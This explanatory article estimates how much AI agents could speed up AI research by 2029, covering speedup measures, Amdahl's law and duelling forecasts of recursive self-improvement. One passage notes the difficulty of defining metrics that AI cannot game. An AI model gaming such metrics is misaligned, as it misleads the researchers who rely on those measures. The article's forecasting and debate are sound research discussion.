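# How much AI agents could speed up AI development by the end of 2029

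## What agents do in AI research and how a speedup is measured

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper to run or safer. In the early 2020s, people did nearly all of it themselves. AI companies now give much of the coding and experimental work to AI agents, which are language models that plan a piece of work, write and run the code for it, read the results and try again. A person sets the goal and checks the output. This is called an agentic workflow. Better AI makes better agents, so a speedup in AI development could lead to further speedups. People disagree about how much agents could speed up AI development between late 2026 and the end of 2029, and much of the disagreement comes from using the word "speedup" for different things.

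### The research cycle

Suppose a team suspects that showing a model its training data in a different order would make it better at mathematics. Someone writes the code to reorder the data, trains two small models that differ only in that order, compares their scores, and checks that any gain is not just luck. If the gain holds up, the team repeats the test with larger models, and an idea that keeps working goes into the full-scale training run for the company's next model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes data collection and most of the coding), running them, and analyzing the results.

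Agents have taken on the most work in the middle stages of this cycle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

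There is less evidence on the other steps. Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps with analysis, such as by drawing charts and finding patterns across runs. They found little data on how well it monitors large training runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene during the run. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

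The work left to people is mostly research judgment, which many in the field call research taste. It is the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, for example, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and agents designed every experiment. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one.

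### One job from start to finish

Anthropic describes an incident in which training jobs started to crash by the tens of thousands after a routine upgrade. An engineer asked Claude to investigate and gave it some text, access to the computing cluster and not much else. Claude worked through the running jobs and tested environment settings, which control how a program behaves, one at a time until it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag. It then confirmed the diagnosis by reliably reproducing the crash, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days.

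If those are eight-hour working days, the agent was 8 to 12 times faster. That figure depends on Anthropic's own guess at how long people would have taken, and the company picked the example. The job also suited an agent unusually well. The problem was already apparent, and nobody had to decide what was worth building. Claude could test the possible causes one by one, and there was little doubt about whether the fix had worked.

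### Four kinds of speedup

The figure of 8 to 12 is a speedup on one task. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measured this kind of speedup more carefully in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (code that adapts a trained model to a new use) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because the baseline was an older model, the study did not measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

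Speedups on single tasks do not add up to a speedup of the whole job, partly because people change what they do when some tasks start to take less time. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) makes this point and distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from the office, such as a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. An agent might build that tool 20 times faster than a person. But if such code is 5% to 20% as valuable as the code people would have written anyway, an hour spent on it yields one to four times the value of an ordinary hour.

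Coding uplift is how many times faster people finish software work with AI than without it. It differs from the increase in their code output because the time they spend coding can change too. At Anthropic, code output per person has risen about eightfold. Assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, Kwa calculates that this rise implies a coding uplift of 4.2 if researchers now spend 95% of their time coding, and 23 if they spend 17%. An outsider who doesn't know how researchers spend their time therefore can't determine the uplift from code output.

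Labor uplift covers all of a researcher's work, including meetings and thinking. The clearest definition is a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company would give up AI assistance, and in exchange all its employees would work X times faster at everything. Its labor uplift, which Greenblatt calls serial labor acceleration, is the X at which it would be indifferent between keeping AI and making this trade. A labor uplift of ten is therefore equivalent to each employee doing ten days of work per calendar day.

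Making researchers work ten times faster speeds up research much more than hiring ten times as many. A larger staff has to divide the work and keep one another informed, and if the third experiment depends on the result of the second, extra people cannot start it early. People who work ten times faster get through the same sequence in a tenth of the time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a model in which the gain in speed from extra coding labor is roughly the square root of the gain in headcount. On that assumption, ten times as many coders would speed up the work by a factor of about 3.2, and a company would need a hundred times as many to match a tenfold speedup. The square root is a modeling choice, but it seems hard to dispute that faster work helps more than a proportional increase in staff.

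It matters a lot which of these quantities a company means. In spring 2026 Anthropic published a staff survey in which the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without AI. Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company could tell what the fourfold figure measured. If it had been a true labor uplift, Greenblatt's median forecast for full automation of coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years.

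The progress multiplier is the current rate of AI capability gains divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research. It is the number that matters most for how soon new capabilities arrive, and it is normally well below the labor uplift. One reason is that researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on testing ideas rather than on final training runs or serving customers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes ideas and compute as dependent on each other, since ideas can't be tested without chips and chips sit idle or run pointless jobs without good ideas. Another reason is that some progress comes simply from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. Under Redwood Research's rough conversion, a labor uplift of 4 yields a progress multiplier of about 1.75.

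Conversely, a seemingly modest progress multiplier implies a large labor uplift, unless something else is driving the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) stresses that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much larger change than making employees 1.7 times more productive. It was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company now makes progress about twice as fast as it historically did. More computing power can also raise the ratio of current to historical progress, so AI's contribution has to be estimated separately.

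### Amdahl's law

Why a large speedup on some tasks shrinks so much on the way to the whole is a matter of arithmetic. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the pace of the whole. If agents make a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leave the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If agents make 40 of the 100 hours in a research project ten times faster, those 40 hours shrink to 4 and the project takes 64 hours, an overall speedup of 1/(0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the speedup would be only 1.67. If incidents like the crashing training jobs fill 5% of an engineer's week, resolving them all ten times faster speeds up the engineer's work overall by a factor of about 1.05.

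| Share of the work that agents speed up | Whole speedup if that share goes 10 times faster | Whole speedup if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The right-hand column partly explains why informed people can disagree so widely. If agents are fast enough, raising their share of the work from 90% to 95% doubles the final speedup. A forecast for 2029 therefore depends largely on the last few tasks that people still do.

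Anthropic has already run into the law. Agents produced so much more code that human review became a new bottleneck. The company now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes, which presumably moves the bottleneck to another step.

There is a catch in applying the formula to research, which is that it holds the mix of work fixed. Real researchers adapt. When coding gets cheap they can run an extra check in place of a long argument about whether the check is needed. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics that allows for this:

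$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $U$ is the labor uplift, $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI, $g$ is the coding uplift, and $\sigma$ measures how easily coding can substitute for other work. When $\sigma = 0$, coding cannot substitute for other work at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. In the example above, where 40% of the work goes ten times faster, $U$ is then 1.56 again. It rises to about 1.9 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and approaches $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, as $\sigma$ approaches 1.

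Kwa argues that the strict case cannot describe Anthropic. If coding was half the work and the other half were a hard bottleneck, sensible researchers would at most have doubled their code output, but it rose eightfold. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as before and that people spend their time rationally, but grants that either assumption could fail, since AI may write wordier code and people may enjoy producing code they do not need. The argument is still a fair reason to treat Amdahl's law as the cautious end of a range when we know only how much faster coding has become.

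### Units of progress and two milestones

Forecasters often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company triples its training compute and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. Agents that do research mainly affect algorithmic efficiency.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, measures capability by results, combining many benchmarks into one score. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relate effective compute to ECI by assuming that every tenfold rise adds the same number of ECI points. In August 2026 they put the frontier at 161 points, rising by about 15 a year.

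METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Anthropic reports that the horizon of its models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later.

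The exact time horizons are somewhat uncertain. METR estimates how long a task takes humans by averaging their successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

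Forecasts of automation usually predict two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading company would sooner give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* more exactly requires that the AI alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. People might still add something to such a system. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This requires research judgment as well as coding ability.

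Some people expect agents to automate most of AI research by 2027 or 2028. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Others expect scarce experiment compute, the need for human judgment and the messiness of real projects to keep the speedup much smaller for longer. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the research tasks AI can handle inside AI companies are already far shorter than benchmark trends suggest.

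## The case for research being largely automated by 2027 or 2028

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed case for early automation. In its forecasting models, agents take over coding first, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Those algorithms produce better AI systems, which take on more of the research, including choosing experiments, and progress accelerates until AI does all of the research better than people. The group has published forecasts with specific dates since April 2025, so we can compare them with what happened.

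### How the forecasts moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. AI takes over coding around the start of 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, follows by the end of that year.

The *AI 2027* team thought its own scenario was on the fast side. Its members considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028, and that others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

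The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less speedup from AI that still needed human coders. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts again, to medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. The dates barely changed in August, when Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

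The largest change came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a progress multiplier of 1.7. That is the main reason they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

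A group whose forecast dates move by years within twelve months can't be very sure of any one date. But it moved them later when the evidence was weak and sooner when agents improved, which makes it less likely that the group would have predicted 2027 whatever happened.

### A model with three parameters

The group's simplest model dates from August 2026. Lifland and colleagues start from today's coding uplift, assume a rate of growth, and ask when the uplift will be high enough for an Automated Coder. Without AI the uplift is 1, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The model assumes that this contribution doubles at a steady interval. If $u_0$ is the uplift today, $u_{AC}$ the target and $d$ the doubling time, the wait is

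$$t = d\,\log_2\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so an Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. The uplift passes 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November, and half of the total rise comes in the last five months. Under this model, full automation would be less than a year away when the uplift reached 5 in mid-2027, though it could easily seem much further off.

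The starting value of 2 is a compromise between conflicting estimates. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Responses to Anthropic's staff survey averaged 4. Greenblatt privately estimated a labor uplift of 1.7.

The growth rate also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every 2 months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the higher figure, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower. Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. This doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate AI's contribution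 by the same factor, but it makes growth look faster than it is if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows.

The result depends heavily on the starting value. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers fixed and counts from mid-August 2026.

| Coding uplift at the start | Doublings needed | Wait in months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
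| 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 5 | January 2027 |

AI's contribution is five times larger at an uplift of 2 than at 1.2, a difference that amounts to a year of progress. The comparison with 10 is rough, because the estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, is of labor uplift rather than coding uplift and dates from November. Counting from then, the model gives April 2027. With Kokotajlo's numbers, coding uplift would not reach 10 until about December 2027, so if Cotra is right, the August model was about a year behind.

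The doubling time also matters a lot. With a starting uplift of 2, an Automated Coder arrives in November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and in June 2029 if it is 8 months. The target matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. This helps because the target is the hardest of the three numbers to check in advance.

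### Time horizons, revenue and the pace of events

The group's older method extrapolates METR's time horizon to the length that would mark an Automated Coder. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the requirement from tasks that take a skilled person three years to tasks that take one year, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, that judgment brings the date forward by about six months.

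A third method uses revenue as a sign of capability. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder. This method is less direct, since revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

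Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three methods before seeing what they implied, and was struck that the results were nearly the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but he chose all the inputs, and the methods share a model of how fast computing power and algorithms improve, so all three could easily be wrong together.

The fourth check compares real events with the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%. In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 65% it would take until December 2027. The group also expects growth in training compute and staff to slow, so its February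 estimate at the 65% pace was mid-2028.

Individual predictions varied widely around this average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and growth in computing power was mostly on pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The speedup of AI research from using AI was much further behind. The authors estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario.

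Uplift is the measure most relevant to how soon research will be automated, so the overall pace of 75% probably made the scenario look more accurate on that question than it was. But three months after the August grading, the group derived a progress multiplier of 1.7 from METR's report, which is about five months ahead of the scenario. Either uplift grew extraordinarily fast during 2026, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

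### Dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher

In November Lifland and colleagues forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher with several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
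| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI's progress multiplier is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The group reasons that the simple extrapolations of research judgment, task automation and reported uplift could be too slow, because they leave out any further acceleration from automation. The staff reports could also be too optimistic, which would have the opposite effect. The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback from automation. In most of its runs, AI's research judgment was also already quite good in September 2026, and in the typical run it matched a median human researcher's. Adding the requirement of a 1.2 multiplier in May 2026 moves the date later, because this implies slower growth over the summer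 than most of those runs have.

The February date is questionable because it relies on a small and unusual set of the model's runs. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times or more by November. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A measurement that surprises the forecasters this much is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. The extrapolations that point to the second half of 2027 seem a better guide to what the group's evidence supports, and most of them still put the milestone in 2027.

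### Why acceleration could compound

A doubled pace of AI research would matter even if it never rose further, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it will probably keep rising. If AI already helps researchers this much, better AI should help them more, and the next improvement should come sooner. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year. A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson also gives about a year, if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

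An example with invented numbers shows why the strength of the feedback matters so much. Suppose progress now runs at 1.7 times the old pace, and the pace doubles each time AI advances by as much as it used to in a year. The first such advance takes about 7 months, the second 3.5 and the third less than 2. If the pace rises by only 20% each time, the three advances take about 7, 6 and 5 months, and the difference in pace between the two cases keeps growing after that.

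| Effect of each year's worth of progress on the pace | Months for 3 years' worth | Months for 10 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 71 |
| Raises it by 20% | 18 | 36 |
| Doubles it | 12 | 14 |

Weak feedback is hard to distinguish from no feedback over the next three years' worth of progress. So people who agree about how fast AI is improving now can still disagree by years about when it will reach a distant milestone.

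Cotra also says that ideas get harder to find, which slows progress. Before AI helped much, companies compensated by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Hiring can't easily keep up with a doubled pace, so AI's uplift has to keep growing to sustain that pace, and has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

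Training also takes time, and a better algorithm doesn't help with research until a company has trained a model with it. The group's earlier forecasting model left out this delay, and when Lifland and colleagues added it in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the forecast. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, suspected that the forecasting model still left out other delays of this kind. He therefore gave a 25% chance that getting from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would take at least six months, regardless of the model's output.

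### What people at AI companies expect

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had met its previous goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The system OpenAI describes works under human supervision and is less capable than a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company could have such a system and still want its best people to choose the research. At present, OpenAI's staff set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI also defined "intern" and did the measuring itself, so meeting the first deadline is only moderate evidence that it will meet the next.

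Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, will happen by the end of 2028.

AI companies' recent forecasts have been fairly accurate, even though the companies benefit from excitement about their products. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had mostly expected too little. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If OpenAI's March 2028 target also slips by up to a year, the automated researcher would arrive by March 2029. If the 18-month wait from September 2026 instead stretches in the same proportion, to as much as three times its length, it could take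 until 2031.

The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers' predictions, but not much, because many other researchers expect automating coding to take longer. It argues that if nobody at these companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't happen, so the fact that some do expect it should count slightly in favor.

A milder version of the early view allows until the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no effort to slow down. Small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can move the date a lot, so the lack of such a system in 2027 would not refute this version.

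### What the forecast depends on

The November dates depend first on METR being right about how much progress has sped up at Anthropic and how much of the speedup comes from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks experiment compute probably explains a large part of the speedup, which would leave less automation to extrapolate from. The August dates do not have this weakness, but they are later and rely more on Anthropic's staff surveys.

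The forecast also assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task. In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is above 100%, so it eventually reaches 100%. The forecasters chose this ceiling because they find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding task forever. That seems right in the long run, but by Amdahl's law a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay the date by years.

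Research judgment also has to keep improving. In early results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on a test of research judgment, which is one reason Halstead expects coding automation sooner. But the test uses tasks with checkable answers, and researchers make many decisions that no one can check soon. Halstead also thinks AI's honesty and sound reasoning, rather than its technical skill, could come to limit how much work companies can give it. Lifland worries about data. The model assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms, so progress would be slower if AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute for data from people.

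Building AI that beats experts in every field is a further step beyond automating AI research. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, and that the further step could require data from fields outside AI that is slow to collect. A company might therefore automate its own research in 2027 and still take much longer to build AI that can do every expert's job.

All of these dates depend on companies going as fast as they technically can. Lifland and colleagues hope companies won't. They think no company is on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

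## The case for a smaller and slower speedup

Most people who expect a smaller speedup accept that agents now write much of the code at AI companies, but doubt that this makes AI development as a whole much faster. Some hold a strong version of this view, in which research needs several inputs that cannot replace one another, such as ideas, chips, data and time for experiments, so the inputs that aren't automated limit how fast it can go. Others hold a moderate version. They accept that agents could bring large gains on well-specified work, but expect the need for human direction, review and experiments to limit the total speedup to a small multiple.

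### Weak links

Economists call steps in production "weak links" when all of them are necessary and doing more of one can't make up for too little of another. If the steps in AI research are weak links, Amdahl's law applies in full, and the steps that agents don't speed up limit the overall speedup. Once agents code instantly, improving their coding further can't speed up the research, and a team needs more chips or a different kind of experiment.

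If research works like this, most of the gain comes late. Suppose agents take over another tenth of the original work each year and do it instantly. Research would go only twice as fast after five years and 3.3 times as fast after seven, but ten times as fast after nine. So if there are weak links, we should expect years of impressive automation with modest results. Research could still speed up suddenly when agents take over the last tenth, so this is a stronger argument against a large speedup by 2029 than against one ever happening.

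Some bottlenecks may not be visible yet, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, point out in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The importance of good reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, was not clear until they turned out to be useful. Power for data centers got little attention until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the centers. If many such bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speedup of the parts of AI development that suit AI would speed up the whole only a little.

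The usual reply is that the inputs can partly replace one another, as in Kwa's formula. With plenty of cheap labor, a team can stop failing runs sooner and learn more from small experiments. But Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model at a time. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets could miss ideas like these.

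Economists have started to model how these inputs combine. In a paper described by METR (2026), two METR researchers and seven other economists work through several simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research.

### Erdil's doubts about a software-only explosion

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said his main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo was about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, but its AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use both, and each improvement helps them find the next. Erdil's example of the result is ten years of progress in six months, which would be a progress multiplier of 20.

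Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Erdil still expects fast progress in the near term, with AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

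Erdil's dates have also moved. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who were then starting a company to automate all work, expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) gives their forecast as 2045 or later and lists among the themes the need for complementary innovations, meaning other advances that AI depends on to have its full effect. Erdil's earlier and later forecasts may not describe quite the same milestone, but his date seems to have moved at least five years closer in 19 months.

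Kokotajlo replies that companies will probably automate AI research first, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for far more data than people use to disappear fairly quickly after that. This would answer the worry about fixed data, but it assumes that automated researchers can fix the problem using the chips they have, which is close to the point in dispute.

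*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) offers some independent evidence on what kind of work improves training data. Patel and a Princeton student compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the first stage of training) than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic text. Agents could plausibly do that work without waiting for outside experts. The study doesn't settle whether later stages of training, where models learn professional skills, depend more on data from people.

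Another objection is that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, may be too weak to sustain itself. Ideas get harder to find, so the loop continues only if better AI adds research ability fast enough to compensate. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep going, even with AI doing all the research. As a rough illustration, if each gain leads to another one-fifth as large, an initial gain of 1 adds 0.2, then 0.04, and the total approaches 1.25. If each further gain is one-tenth as large, the total approaches 1.11. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that this estimate could do so too.

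The length of each round of AI development also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite at a fixed date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. If a company needs three months to train and test each new model before the next can build on it, it gets only four rounds a year, however fast its agents think. The paper also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. This argument therefore rules out the most extreme explosions but still easily allows a tenfold speedup.

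### Work that is hard to check

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument was about how society adopts new technology, although they are often described as the main opponents of the *AI 2027* view. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than with a superintelligent species. Narayanan likes the example of factories, whose owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. It took 40 years to develop the layouts, training and management needed to benefit from electricity.

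Slow change in factories or hospitals doesn't stop an AI company from speeding up its own research, as Narayanan acknowledged in a July 2026 keynote. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) says its framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. The framework therefore isn't evidence that no such discontinuity will come.

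They argue that, within AI research, AI is much better at work whose results are easy to check. Speed and efficiency are easy to measure, so agents could improve them greatly, but nobody has a clear test for creativity. Narayanan distinguishes two things that a company might call recursive self-improvement. In the first, an AI system tries many small changes to its design and keeps the ones that work, which resembles the automated tuning that researchers have used for years. In the second, it replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. A company could achieve the first and still be a long way from the second.

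In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that AI will be able to do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would then do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize, and would remain the bottleneck. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field as a whole slows down. It is probably too early to tell whether this is happening at AI companies.

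Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended work. Part of their evidence is their own experiment, in which expert reviewers rejected both research papers that agents wrote. They call the findings tentative, and two papers is a very small sample.

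The best reply comes from Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. As late as early 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now argues that AI research has many checkable proxies, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Successes on narrow tasks also spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and both turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

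Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is defining a metric that AI cannot game. Both points seem partly right. Agents can make a lot of progress on the proxies that researchers already trust, and this may be enough for a large speedup. It is less clear that they can decide which new proxies to trust, and a wrong choice could waste months of otherwise efficient research.

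### A small multiple

Software engineering is the nearest precedent for the moderate version. AI as Normal Technology divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing and maintenance. Before AI, writing and debugging took perhaps a third of the time. If they now took no time and the rest stayed the same, the whole process would go 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are arguably growing. At companies where AI writes nearly all the code, he sees products shipping moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users.

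Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a similar middle position on AI research. It predicts a year or more of rapid progress because coding assistants make building models much easier, but does not treat a self-sustaining loop as inevitable.

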